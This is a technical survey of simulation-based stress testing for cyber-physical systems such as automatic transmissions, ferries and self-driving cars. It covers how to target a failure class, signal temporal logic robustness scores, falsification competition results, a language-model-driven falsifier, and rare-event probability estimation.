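A written failure class affects a search only once someone builds it into the program. This can be done at five points: a filter on failures already found, the test that decides what counts as a failure, the reward, the set of disturbances the search may use, and a generator that produces runs from the class. At some of these points the class is a hard restriction, so runs outside it do not count, while at others it is soft guidance, a score that favours the class but still permits other runs.

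A toy simulator makes the differences easy to calculate. It has three possible runs:

- **Unavoidable collision** (probability 0.001): a pedestrian walks into the side of a car that has already stopped.
- **At-fault collision** (probability 0.00001): sensor errors make the car drive into a pedestrian in plain view.
- **Safe run** (probability 0.99899): the pedestrian crosses unharmed.

The designer's target class is "collisions that are the car's fault". A search for the most likely failure, with no target class specified, returns an unavoidable collision, which is a hundred times more probable than an at-fault one. Random sampling needs 100,000 runs on average to produce an at-fault collision.

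| Where the class enters | Hard or soft? | What the tester needs from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hard for the results, no effect on the search | Logs detailed enough to check the class |
| Failure test | Hard, if the penalty for missing the class is large enough | A failure signal that the tester or the supplier can rewrite |
| Reward | Soft | Some measure of whether, or how nearly, a run belongs to the class |
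| Permitted disturbances | Hard for causes, no effect on conduct | Direct control of the disturbances, or a supplier willing to limit them |
| Generator | Usually soft | Direct control of the disturbances, plus example runs or a formal specification |

### Filtering finished failures

A filter is the easiest of the five to add, because the search program stays as it is. In the toy simulator, random sampling produces 100 unavoidable collisions for every at-fault one, so the filter keeps about one failure in 101, and the designer still needs 100,000 runs to get it. Filtering the output of a most-likely-failure search is worse, because the search returns only the unavoidable collision and the filter rejects it, leaving the designer with no failures.

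How much search effort a filter wastes depends on how much the failures overlap with the class. In *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020) ran an existing falsification program on a simulated automatic transmission, a conventional system controlled by throttle and brake inputs. The requirement was that speed stay below 120 for 30 seconds. All 30 searches found a violation, but in 29 of them the driver pressed both pedals at once, which the team had ruled out as unrealistic. With a different requirement and input rule, all 30 violations passed the filter.

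Lee and colleagues discuss a filter for finding encounters in which ACAS X fails and the older TCAS does not. A tester could search for failures of ACAS X, replay each on TCAS, and keep those that TCAS resolves. But because TCAS plays no part in the search itself, every failure found could be one that TCAS shares. Their alternative, differential adaptive stress testing, runs the two simulators in parallel and rewards a difference in outcome. This puts the class in the reward instead of the filter, but requires simulating both systems in every run.

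### Changing what counts as a failure

Replacing the failure set E with the stated class is a hard constraint in the mathematics of AST, but in the program it holds only if the penalty for ending a run outside E is large enough. In the toy simulator, the penalty must exceed about 11.5, because the at-fault collision has a log-likelihood of −11.5 and the safe run has a log-likelihood of almost zero.

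The bigger difficulty is that a smaller E is harder to hit. About one random run in 990 ends in a collision, but only one in 100,000 ends in an at-fault collision. If all runs that miss E receive the same final penalty, the reward doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that the likelihood part of the reward can also lead the search away from failure, because it favors likely disturbances and a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely ones.

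They tested this on the hand-written crosswalk driver. Their target was any collision, but they removed the distance between car and pedestrian from the reward and started the pedestrian six metres out, where ordinary walking does not cause a collision. Deep reinforcement learning found no failure in 100 iterations, though tree search did. When they halved the time step, which doubled the number of choices in a run, tree search found none either.

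Go-Explore, an algorithm first developed for hard video games, found collisions in both versions. It stores points that earlier runs have reached, returns to one by replaying the same disturbances, and explores from there. Deep reinforcement learning had performed best in an easier version with the distance reward, but average disturbances were enough to cause a collision in that version, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its later failure came from removing the distance reward.

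Keeping a distance reward does not solve the problem if it measures distance to the wrong thing. Suppose the designer narrows E to at-fault collisions but still scores other runs by the gap between car and pedestrian. The unavoidable collision has a gap of zero, so at the crosswalk's rates its final penalty is 10,000, compared with 12,000 for a run that ends with the pedestrian two metres away. This draws the search towards the collision the designer wanted to exclude.

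The guide has to measure closeness to the class. A robustness score can do this for a class written in STL. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, instead used the share of time steps in which the car broke a set of driving rules, both to narrow E and to replace the distance.

### Putting the class in the reward

The designer can also leave every collision in E and subtract a fixed penalty from those outside the class. The scores in the toy simulator are then:

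- Unavoidable collision: ln 0.001 − penalty = −6.9 − penalty
- At-fault collision: ln 0.00001 = −11.5

The search returns the at-fault collision only when the penalty exceeds ln 100, about 4.6. With a penalty of 4, it still returns the unavoidable collision, so the designer gains nothing from stating a class.

A penalty sets how much likelihood the designer will give up to get a failure in the stated class. A penalty of 3 means that the designer prefers an at-fault failure unless it is more than about 20 times less likely than the best alternative, since e³ ≈ 20. That may be sensible if the designer is unsure where the edge of the class should be. But a designer who wants only failures in the class can't calculate the necessary penalty beforehand, because it depends on the likelihoods of failures that the search hasn't found yet.

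A penalty that worked on shorter runs may also be too small for longer ones. If the in-class failure takes 100 steps, each 10% less likely than the corresponding step of its rival, the gap in log-likelihood is about 10.5. One remedy is a bonus for the class that exceeds the largest total log-likelihood loss possible in any run. This requires limits on the disturbances, because the loss has no maximum under an unbounded bell curve.

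### Limiting the disturbances

If the designer prevents the pedestrian from walking into a stopped car, the unavoidable collision disappears from the toy simulator and every remaining failure belongs to the stated class. But the at-fault collision is hardly any easier to find, because random sampling among the permitted runs still needs 99,900 attempts on average, down from 100,000.

Limits on disturbances restrict the causes of failure, so they suit classes defined by cause but are an imprecise way to target classes defined by the system's behaviour. For example, a pedestrian who keeps walking towards the car may produce a collision for which the car is not to blame in one run and expose a braking fault in another, and banning the movement removes both.

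The search also has to navigate the permitted region. The crudest method, which optimisation researchers call the death penalty, is to discard every forbidden input. Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not work well in general, and compare three alternatives.

*Embedding* rewrites the requirement as "if the inputs obey the constraint, the system behaves correctly". A run violates this only if its inputs obey the constraint and the system misbehaves.

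*Priority* scores the constraint first. In the team's main setting, the search minimizes a score that is at least 10 for every forbidden input and at most 9 for every permitted one, so it enters the permitted region before it concentrates on causing a failure. Forbidden inputs still receive graded scores, which guide the search toward the permitted region.

*Priority without simulation* saves time by not simulating forbidden inputs, but the search then gets no information about how close those inputs would come to causing a failure.

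The team ran each method 30 times on each problem, with a 600-second limit. The cases below show how much the results varied. The magnet controller is a neural network, and the other two systems are conventional.

| System and input constraint | Unconstrained: failures found (permitted ones) | Embedding | Priority | Priority without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: never both pedals at once | 30 (1) | 18 | 2 | 0 |
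| Fuel control: pedal never lower than ten seconds earlier | 30 (1) | 23 | 29 | 29 |
| Magnet controller: target position never lower than six seconds earlier | 20 (0) | 11 | 16 | 15 |

The pedal constraint requires one pedal to be at exactly zero at every moment, so only a very small fraction of inputs are permitted. The priority methods probably did so badly there because they used their search time trying to find permitted inputs. Zhang and colleagues also found that too strong a priority can weaken the search. In one transmission problem, raising the base number (which separates the two scores) from 10 to 1,000 cut the successes from 15 to 6. In another, the same change raised them from 25 to 28, so a designer would have to try several settings.

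### Generating runs from the class

A generator draws disturbances from a distribution concentrated on the class. A perfect generator would produce the at-fault collision every time. Testers can train a generator on examples, as with diffusion models, or sample disturbances that satisfy an STL formula. When the class is rare, training requires examples of the same failures the generator is meant to produce, and collecting 100 examples of the at-fault collision by random sampling would take ten million runs.

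A trained generator provides soft guidance, since some of its output will fall outside the class. It also produces failures more often than they would naturally occur, so a probability estimate needs the p(x)/q(x) correction. If half of its runs are at-fault collisions, each collision gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5.

The strictest generators come with a mathematical guarantee. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) describes how to compute tests that expose every fault in a stated class. Here a fault is a defect in the system, such as an output stuck at "false", and a failure is a run that reveals the defect. The designer writes the requirements and the fault class in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes true-or-false signals over a sequence of steps.

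Their introductory example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. A camera must photograph any car on the farm road that races off the moment its light turns green. The designer wants a test for a camera signal stuck at "false", but the requirements don't specify when the light changes, so a fixed list of inputs won't do. The computed test reacts to what the controller does:

1. Report no car on the farm road, and wait. The requirements oblige the controller to turn the highway light green eventually, which means the farm light is red.
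2. Report a waiting car. The controller must eventually turn the farm light green.
3. As soon as it does, report that the car has gone. The controller must now trigger the camera.

A controller with the stuck signal has to violate a requirement somewhere in this sequence, however its programmers wrote it.

To find such tests, the program treats testing as a game in which the tester picks the inputs and the system picks the outputs. It looks for a strategy that makes the following formula true against every possible system:

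(φ[o ← o′] ∧ δ) → ¬φ

Here φ is the set of requirements, o is the output the tester sees, o′ is the output before the fault altered it, and δ describes the fault. In words, if the system would have met its requirements with o′, and the fault turned o′ into o, then the run violates the requirements. The program first looks for a test that catches a fault that occurs only once. If none exists, it tries faults that recur forever, then faults that become permanent, and finally faults present from the start.

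The guarantee holds only if all inputs and outputs are true-or-false signals, the system is correct apart from the fault, and the fault shows at a single output, although the method can be extended to several outputs. The test must also run for long enough, and Bloem and colleagues leave the user to judge how long that is. The program may fail to find a test that exists, though not for many common fault types, such as a stuck output. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the requirements.

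A test can miss a fault deeper inside the system. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an output that sticks only if the first input was "false". A test that starts with "true" never triggers this fault, even though it would detect an output that was always stuck.

The method was tried on hand-written C++ code that handles equipment faults on a satellite. Computing tests for one combination of signal and fault took between three minutes and 27 hours. The researchers then made small changes to the code, such as deleting a line or swapping "and" for "or", and kept the 73 altered versions that violated the requirements. The computed tests caught 52 of them. Random testing caught 69 with 10,000 steps and no more with 100,000. The computed tests caught three that random testing had missed, for a combined total of 72. The 21 versions that the computed tests missed don't contradict the guarantee,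 because the alterations were not limited to the stated fault class, but they do show that tests guaranteed to detect one class can miss many other defects.

Learned systems fit these conditions poorly. Bloem and colleagues assume that a program is correct apart from a simple fault, which is plausible for code written by competent programmers. But a trained network has no correct version that it differs from in just one place. Reducing camera images to a handful of true-or-false signals would also discard much of what makes such networks fail.

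### How much does access to the simulator matter?

By contrast, searches over random seeds use little information and offer no guarantee. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel compare such a search with a better-informed one on software for a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. The software is a hand-written planner that follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing speed.

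In the grey-box version, the search has access to the position and heading of every vessel, and it sets the other vessels' speed and heading and the errors in the ferry's tracking. In the black-box version, it selects only seeds, as the ACAS X search did. The grey-box search produced 4,493 failures in 50,000 simulated runs (9.0%), and the black-box search produced 4,035 in the same number of runs (8.1%).

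Vatle and colleagues conclude that testers can use the black-box version without much loss. Their comparison supports this for the number of failures, but it didn't measure the failures' variety or likelihood. It also produced only one count for each version. Runs within an adaptive search influence one another, so a second pair of searches might give a different gap.

Access matters more for enforcing a class than one would expect from these totals. A tester who can set only the simulator's random seeds cannot forbid a disturbance or supply one from a generator. That tester has to enforce the class through the failure signal and the miss distance, which the simulator's supplier computes, or through a filter if the supplier provides logs.

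The ferry team had to change its own failure test because most of the first failures were collisions in which another vessel rammed the ferry while it was standing still. The team redefined a failure as a collision in which the ferry was also moving. This hard restriction adds only one condition, but "moving" is a rough substitute for "at fault". In one failure that met the new definition, a vessel travelling at 4.6 metres per second turned towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. The ferry was moving at 0.7 metres per second, could not steer away, and updated its information about other vessels only every four seconds. The new definition also excludes collisions in which the ferry has wrongly stopped directly in another vessel's path.

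### What does narrowing the target cost?

A search held to a class does not report failures outside it. Vatle and colleagues point out that if a stationary object blocked the route, the ferry would stop and might never move again. Their search would not report this because there would be no collision. The choice of enforcement point affects how much the tester loses. A filter wastes the most simulation, but it leaves the rejected failures in the logs, where someone can examine them later. A limit on disturbances prevents the excluded failures from occurring in the simulator at all.

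Finding no failure in the class does not prove that the class is empty. In the toy simulator, 100,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing the at-fault collision, and about 300,000 are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. This calculation requires random sampling and an assumed minimum probability for the failure. Adaptive searches have no comparable figure because their runs depend on earlier ones.

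In some of the experiments above, searches found no failure even though one existed. Two search methods found no collision in the crosswalk scene with the shorter time step, but Go-Explore found one. On the transmission with the pedal constraint, none of the 30 searches that skipped forbidden simulations found a permitted failure, but 18 of the 30 that used embedding did.

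## How does a temporal-logic formula guide a search?

When a run misses the failure class, the search needs a score for how narrowly it missed. Any class written as a signal temporal logic (STL) formula has such a score, called the formula's robustness. Robustness is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it, and its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

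### Calculating robustness

A program works outwards from the innermost part of the formula, with one rule for each operator. In the table, ρ stands for robustness.

| Part of the formula | Its robustness |
|---|---|
| A comparison, such as speed ≤ 120 | The margin, here 120 − speed |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | The larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ | The smallest value of ρ(φ) in the time window |
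| eventually φ | The largest value of ρ(φ) in the time window |

"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard test problem, a simulated car with a conventional automatic transmission. The requirement is G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120), which means that speed must always stay at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is the smallest margin in that window, which is 120 minus the top speed.

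The search chooses the throttle at seven evenly spaced times over 50 seconds and the brake pressure at three, ten numbers in all, and the simulator interpolates between them. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20-second window, so the robustness is about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the window ends, which the requirement allows. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 within the window, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the run is a counterexample.

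A pass/fail check would give the same result for the first run as for a run in which the car never moves, but their robustness scores differ by almost 120. Falsification therefore becomes a minimisation problem. The program simulates inputs, uses their scores to choose new inputs that should score lower, and repeats until one scores below zero.

A formula for a failure class describes the runs the designer wants to find, so the search looks for inputs that satisfy the formula instead of inputs that violate it. The designer can still use an ordinary falsification program by giving it the negated formula, because an input that violates "not ψ" satisfies ψ (*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, 2015). Robustness doesn't measure how likely a run is, so a search that uses it alone lacks the preference for probable failures that defines adaptive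 stress testing.

### Where the score gives poor guidance

Minimums and maximums each return one value, so a single moment of the run usually determines the score. A car that peaks at 121 scores −1 whether it holds that speed for an instant or for twenty seconds. A change to the input can therefore improve most of a run without changing its score. The score also has kinks where the decisive moment changes, and it can jump where a tiny change in input makes the system switch gear or mode.

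Other formulas produce flat regions in the robustness score. Four of the standard transmission requirements are that the car stays in a particular gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Gears are whole numbers, so the score sticks at fixed levels such as 0.5, where it gives a search no indication of which change would help. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's approach to this problem. ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition in which falsification programs get ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One entrant, ATheNA, combines robustness with hints that its developers write by hand after studying the system. For two of the gear requirements, they gave robustness a weight of zero and relied on the hints alone. When entrants could choose the shape of the input signals, ATheNA falsified one of these two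 requirements in four of ten attempts and the other in none.

Mixed units cause another problem. The braking class from earlier combines braking below 2 m/s² with a gap below 0.5 metres. Suppose the car brakes at 3 m/s² and never comes within 20 metres of the pedestrian. The braking condition misses by 1 and the gap condition by 19.5, so "and" returns −19.5. A disturbance that made the car brake less firmly without bringing it any closer would leave the score unchanged. At this level of braking, the gap condition alone determines the score until the gap falls below 1.5 metres, because its numbers are larger. Yet the designer cares at least as much about the car's conduct as about the outcome, which the gap measures.

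When a run still satisfies the requirement, the condition with the smaller numbers dominates the score instead. For the requirement "speed stays below 120 and engine speed stays below 4,750 rpm", a speed of 100 and an engine speed of 3,000 rpm give margins of 20 and 1,750, so the score depends only on the speed. But the engine limit is much easier to break. In the 2025 competition, random sampling broke the engine limit in all ten attempts, after 7.6 simulations on average, and never broke the speed limit.

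### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to put all comparisons on one scale. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2021) requires every measured quantity and threshold to lie between −1 and 1. If the designer of the braking class expects gaps of up to 50 metres and braking of up to 10 m/s², dividing by those ranges turns the two misses into −0.39 and −0.1. The gap miss is still larger, but braking now begins to count when the gap shrinks to 5.5 metres instead of 1.5. The designer's choice of ranges therefore determines which condition the search works on first.

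Innes and Ramamoorthy also replace the minimum with an average. When some conditions fail, the score for "and" is the average over all the conditions, with satisfied ones counted as zero. The two misses above average about −0.25, and improving either one raises the score. When all the conditions hold, the score is a geometric mean, and its sign still matches whether the formula is satisfied. "Always" averages over time in the same way, so a long violation scores worse than a brief one.

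The averaged score can jump when a margin crosses zero. With margins of 0.4 and almost zero, the formula gives √1.4 − 1, or about 0.18. If the second margin slips just below zero, the score drops to just below zero too. A run on the edge of violation can therefore look fairly safe, and averaging over a long run makes this worse, because one dangerous moment among thousands of safe ones has little effect on the score. This matters less for Innes and Ramamoorthy, who wanted to map how well a robot arm performs across its whole workspace, than it would for someone searching for a single violation.

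Averages can also give a higher score for good timing, whereas plain robustness measures only how far a quantity is from its threshold. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) mentions alternatives that measure, for example, how long before a deadline the required event happens.

ForeSee, another ARCH-COMP entrant, avoids comparing margins in different units. At each "and" or "or", it calculates a margin for one part of the formula and checks only whether the others are true or false. For "speed below 120 and engine speed below 4,750", it might calculate the margin for engine speed and check only whether the speed limit holds. Nobody knows in advance which part will guide the search better, so ForeSee runs a Monte Carlo tree search over the formula. Each branch is a choice of which part to measure, and at the end of a branch an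 ordinary optimiser looks for inputs that lower the chosen margin.

Three transmission requirements suit this method because they combine engine speed with road speed. One requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first four seconds. In the 2025 contest with step-shaped inputs, ForeSee needed an average of 57, 172 and 108 simulations for the three requirements, against 157, 472 and 327 for random sampling. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives higher figures for ForeSee a year later (108, 252 and 149), still well below those for random sampling. ForeSee also uses a good optimiser, so the results don't isolate the benefit of avoiding mixed units.

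A tester with several requirements for one system can also share simulations among them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the score of any untried input and the uncertainty of that prediction, and then simulates the most promising input. The entrant Ψ-TaLiRo uses a version called ConBO-LS, which joins all of a system's requirements with "and", exploits the dependencies between them, and drops each requirement once a run has violated it. It gets 1,500 simulations for the whole set, whereas other entrants get 1,500 for each requirement. On the three mixed requirements it needed more simulations than random sampling (305, 782 and 472), and some attempts failed. Those counts include simulations used for the other seven transmission requirements, so they overstate how many each requirement needed.

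CRLFal, new in 2026, addresses the problem that a single moment decides the score. It uses reinforcement learning, with a monitor that rewards the search at every step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so the search gets feedback throughout the run instead of one number at the end. With a budget of only 100 simulations, CRLFal found a violation of the 120 speed limit in all ten attempts, after 31 simulations on average. ForeSee found one in eight of ten attempts, averaging 473 simulations. The competition report lists no CRLFal results for the neural-network controllers.

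FReaK, the strongest program of 2025, does most of its searching on a simplified model fitted to the simulations so far. It calculates which states the model can reach and solves for the reachable run with the lowest robustness. Then it tries the corresponding input on the simulator and refits the model if the requirement still holds. FReaK found an input that violated the speed-limit requirement after 4.8 simulations on average. It did not enter in 2026. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner in either year because the programs differ in what they support and how much tuning they need.

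### LLM-Falsifier

All of these programs treat the inputs as unnamed numbers. A person who saw an input named "throttle" and the requirement "speed ≤ 120" would try full throttle to violate it. LLM-Falsifier (Arjomandbigdeli et al., September 2026) has a language model choose the inputs so that the search can use this kind of knowledge.

A parser first extracts the names and ranges of the inputs from the system's files, and the names of the relevant outputs from the formula. The program puts these into a prompt and asks the language model for an input likely to violate the requirement. The model returns one candidate, which for the transmission is a list of ten numbers. The simulator runs it and a monitor calculates the robustness. If the robustness is negative, the search ends. Otherwise the program adds the candidate and its score to the prompt and asks again, keeping the ten most recent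 attempts in order. The search starts with no examples, so the language model also generates the first input to be simulated.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, each adding to the one before:

- **MP1** numbers the inputs without naming them, and gives only the robustness of past attempts.
- **MP2** adds the STL formula and the names of inputs and outputs.
- **MP3** adds the values of the outputs during each past run, at the same times as the input points.
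- **MP4** adds the critical time point and the output values at that moment.

The critical time point is the moment that determines the robustness. For the speed limit, it is the time of the top speed. With nested operators, the program has to trace the calculation down to the innermost comparison. For example, G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0) requires that, from every moment in the first ten seconds, x reaches zero or more between one and three seconds later. In the example run, the outer "always" takes its minimum at 2 seconds, but the value of x that sets this minimum occurs at 3 seconds. Lowering x at 3 seconds reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54. The critical time is therefore 3 seconds, and a prompt that gave 2 would direct attention to the wrong part of the run.

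The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort on 21 of the 2025 competition's requirements, in the setting where entrants choose the shape of their input signals. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked programs by the number of successful attempts out of ten, then by the average number of simulations in those attempts. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 requirements. On six of these, the first simulation in every attempt was a counterexample. Selected results on conventional systems follow, with average simulations in brackets. The chasing-cars system is a line of five cars, and the search controls the first one.

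| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best competition entrant | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed at most 120 for 20 s | 10 (1.0) | FReaK, 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Transmission: if engine below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (4.7) | FReaK, 10 (6.2) | 10 (251.3) |
| Transmission: stay in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting | 0 | FReaK, 10 (2.4) | 3 (932.0) |
| Chasing cars: all gaps above 7.5 for 50 s | 10 (9.0) | FReaK, 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
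| Chasing cars: a nested condition on two gaps (CC5) | 10 (17.1) | ARIsTEO, 10 (31.4) | 10 (28.5) |
| Chasing cars: last gap regularly reaches 8 for 5 s (CC4) | 5 (58.6) | FReaK, 10 (176.7) | 0 |

To save money, LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations, whereas its rivals were allowed 1,500. The lower limit did not affect its results on the 14 requirements where it came first or tied, because all ten attempts succeeded on each of them. It may have reduced the number of successes on other requirements, such as CC4. With only ten attempts, some of the leads could be due to chance, such as 4.7 simulations against 6.2. The lead on the five-car gaps, 9 against 110, is much harder to attribute to chance. On CC5, random sampling needed fewer simulations than every 2025 entrant, so their guidance did not help on that formula.

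The speed limit is an easy case, since full throttle is also the first thing a human tester would try. Familiarity with the benchmarks may have helped too, since they have been public for years and the 2025 competition report prints ATheNA's hints, including high throttle and low braking for this requirement. A comparison on unpublished systems would show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning about names rather than from having read about the problem.

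### Results on neural-network controllers

Four of the 21 requirements concern learned controllers. In three, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a requested position. NN requires that after the magnet strays from that position, it settles close to it within two seconds and stays there for one second. NNβ is the same with a looser tolerance, so it is harder to violate. NNx requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 in the first second and then return to a narrow band around 2. In the fourth, SC, a recurrent network controls a steam condenser and must hold the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run.

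| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| NNβ | 0 | 10 (30.9) | not run |
| NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (192.3) | not run |
| SC | 0 | 10 (45.1) | not run |

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' table gives random sampling a score of zero on the last three requirements. Those entries are probably blanks misread as zeros, because the 2025 competition report says that nobody ran random sampling on these requirements in this setting.

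On NN, the language model succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which is worse than unguided random sampling. The limit of 100 simulations cannot explain this result. If random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average, it has about a 93% chance of success within 100 and should succeed in about nine of ten attempts.

NNx, by contrast, was surprisingly easy. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also succeeded at the first simulation in all ten attempts, using MP1, which contains neither the formula nor any names, so understanding the requirement cannot have been the reason. One untested explanation is that a language model asked for numbers in a narrow range may well reply with a simple pattern, such as the same value throughout, which random sampling would almost never produce. This would explain the result if a constant input happens to violate NNx, and a tendency to produce simple patterns might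 also explain the trouble with NN.

GLLMPro, a similar program that had already entered the 2026 competition, did better with more simulations. It requests up to eight candidates at a time from GPT-5 and discards any it has already tried. Khandait and colleagues report that it succeeded in all ten attempts on each of NN (158 simulations on average) and NNβ (170), while ForeSee succeeded in only five on NNβ. These figures aren't directly comparable with LLM-Falsifier's, because GLLMPro was allowed the full 1,500 simulations and had a more restricted form of input. They do show that language models can find failures in this learned controller, and that a limit of 100 simulations would have stopped many of the successful attempts early.

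### Which parts of the prompt helped?

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the four prompts using GPT-5 nano with low reasoning effort. These rows show how widely the effect varied. Each result is again the number of successes out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

| Requirement | MP1 | MP2 | MP3 | MP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed at most 120 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
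| Transmission: engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| Chasing cars: CC5 | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| Fighter jet: altitude stays above zero | 10 (3.3) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (1.9) | 10 (3.2) |

Names and the formula made the biggest difference for the speed limit, where they are enough to suggest the answer. For the second requirement, the output values helped most, because the car has to go fast early while the engine turns slowly, and finding that balance takes feedback from earlier runs. On CC5, the added information made the results worse, and MP1, with only the bare numbers, did best.

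Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues single out the critical time as particularly helpful, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other additions. Between MP3 and MP4, the four requirements that combine engine speed and road speed improved by 1 to 6 simulations. However, the fighter jet and one of the gear requirements got slightly worse, and CC4 went from three successes to none. With ten attempts each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

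They also ran the full prompt with gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, and GPT-5 nano, both at low reasoning effort, and with GPT-5 mini at high effort. On the requirement that all five cars keep their distance, gpt-oss-20b had no successes, GPT-5 nano had one, and GPT-5 mini had ten. On CC5, gpt-oss-20b needed the fewest simulations, 8.9 against 17.1 for GPT-5 mini. Reasoning effort changed along with the model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

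The stated limitations start with time and money. On the transmission, each round took 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b and 82 seconds with GPT-5 mini, so the method saves time only if simulations are slow. All the experiments together cost about $100. The method also depends on meaningful names and does badly where the score is flat. No model broke the first-gear requirement, and only gpt-oss-20b broke the fourth-gear one, and only once. Finally, the evidence on how the language model reasons comes from gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning of its GPT-5 models. For the speed limit, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning included "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." This is a plausible explanation of the easy successes, but the main results come from a different model.

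### Using robustness to estimate probabilities

Robustness can also be used to estimate how often a system would fail in ordinary use, which a single violation does not establish. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, do this with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. This is possible because many runs come a little closer to violating the rule than the rest, even though few violate it.

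The test case is a simulated car changing lanes on a highway. An obstacle blocks its lane, one vehicle cuts into the overtaking lane, and another merges from the right. The car detects other vehicles with a neural network that processes data from lidar, a laser sensor. The simulator can't produce realistic lidar data, so a statistical model generates the network's errors instead. This model, trained on 65,500 records of the network's behaviour on real roads, determines whether the network misses a vehicle and how far off it places the ones it detects. These errors are the only disturbances. The rest of the software, which tracks vehicles and plans the manoeuvre, is conventional.

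The method repeats a simple cycle:

1. Simulate 250 runs with random detection errors and calculate the robustness of each.
2. Discard the 25 safest runs, and set a threshold at the lowest robustness among them.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a random survivor. Copy it only up to the first moment when its robustness fell below the threshold, then simulate the remainder with fresh errors.
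4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero.

Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimated probability that a run reaches the threshold set after M rounds is 0.9^M, or about 1% after 44 rounds. Multiplying this by the share of the final runs that violate the rule gives the estimated probability of a violation.

Step 3 needs the robustness of an unfinished run. For an "always" formula, this is the smallest margin so far, which cannot rise as the run continues. Innes and Ramamoorthy store the intermediate results for each part of the formula, so each new time step needs only a small update and copied runs can reuse earlier calculations.

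They applied the method to four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The table gives violations per 10,000 runs and their spread over five repetitions. The reference values come from 100,000 ordinary simulations.

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | 250 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 91 | 88 ± 62 | 120 ± 40 |
| No unnecessary braking | 20 | 15 ± 21 | 0 |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 36 | 47 ± 34 | 0 |
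| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.48 | 3.5 ± 18 | 0 |

Splitting clearly beat importance sampling, which draws errors from a distribution that makes failures common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Adaptive importance sampling estimated 0.07 violations per 10,000 for the first rule and practically none for the others. It had learned to produce a narrow set of very improbable failures, so its estimate for the third rule fell even as it found more violations.

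Splitting's advantage over plain random sampling is less certain. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that splitting gives better estimates from fewer simulations, but their random baseline had only 250 runs, and splitting simulates many more. By a rough count, the safe-distance rule takes 45 rounds, or 1,100 partial re-simulations on top of the first 250. Plain sampling with 1,350 full runs would have a standard error of about 26 per 10,000, less than half the spread that splitting showed. Splitting should help most when failures are very rare, yet for the rarest rule its average estimate was seven times too high, and the spread was five times that average. They acknowledge that it is hard to compare how much simulation their method and others need, and they plan comparisons with equal computing effort.

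Flat scores are also a problem for splitting, because if all 250 runs have the same robustness, the method has no basis for discarding any. On the rarest rule, this happened unacceptably often when the number discarded per round was too low or too high. A badly scaled formula makes splitting slower and noisier, but the estimate still converges on the right value with enough starting runs. The estimated probability also depends on how realistic the error model and traffic are, and this experiment used only one traffic scene, with fixed starting positions and vehicles that did not react to the car.

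## How can a search avoid blameless failures and repeated ones?

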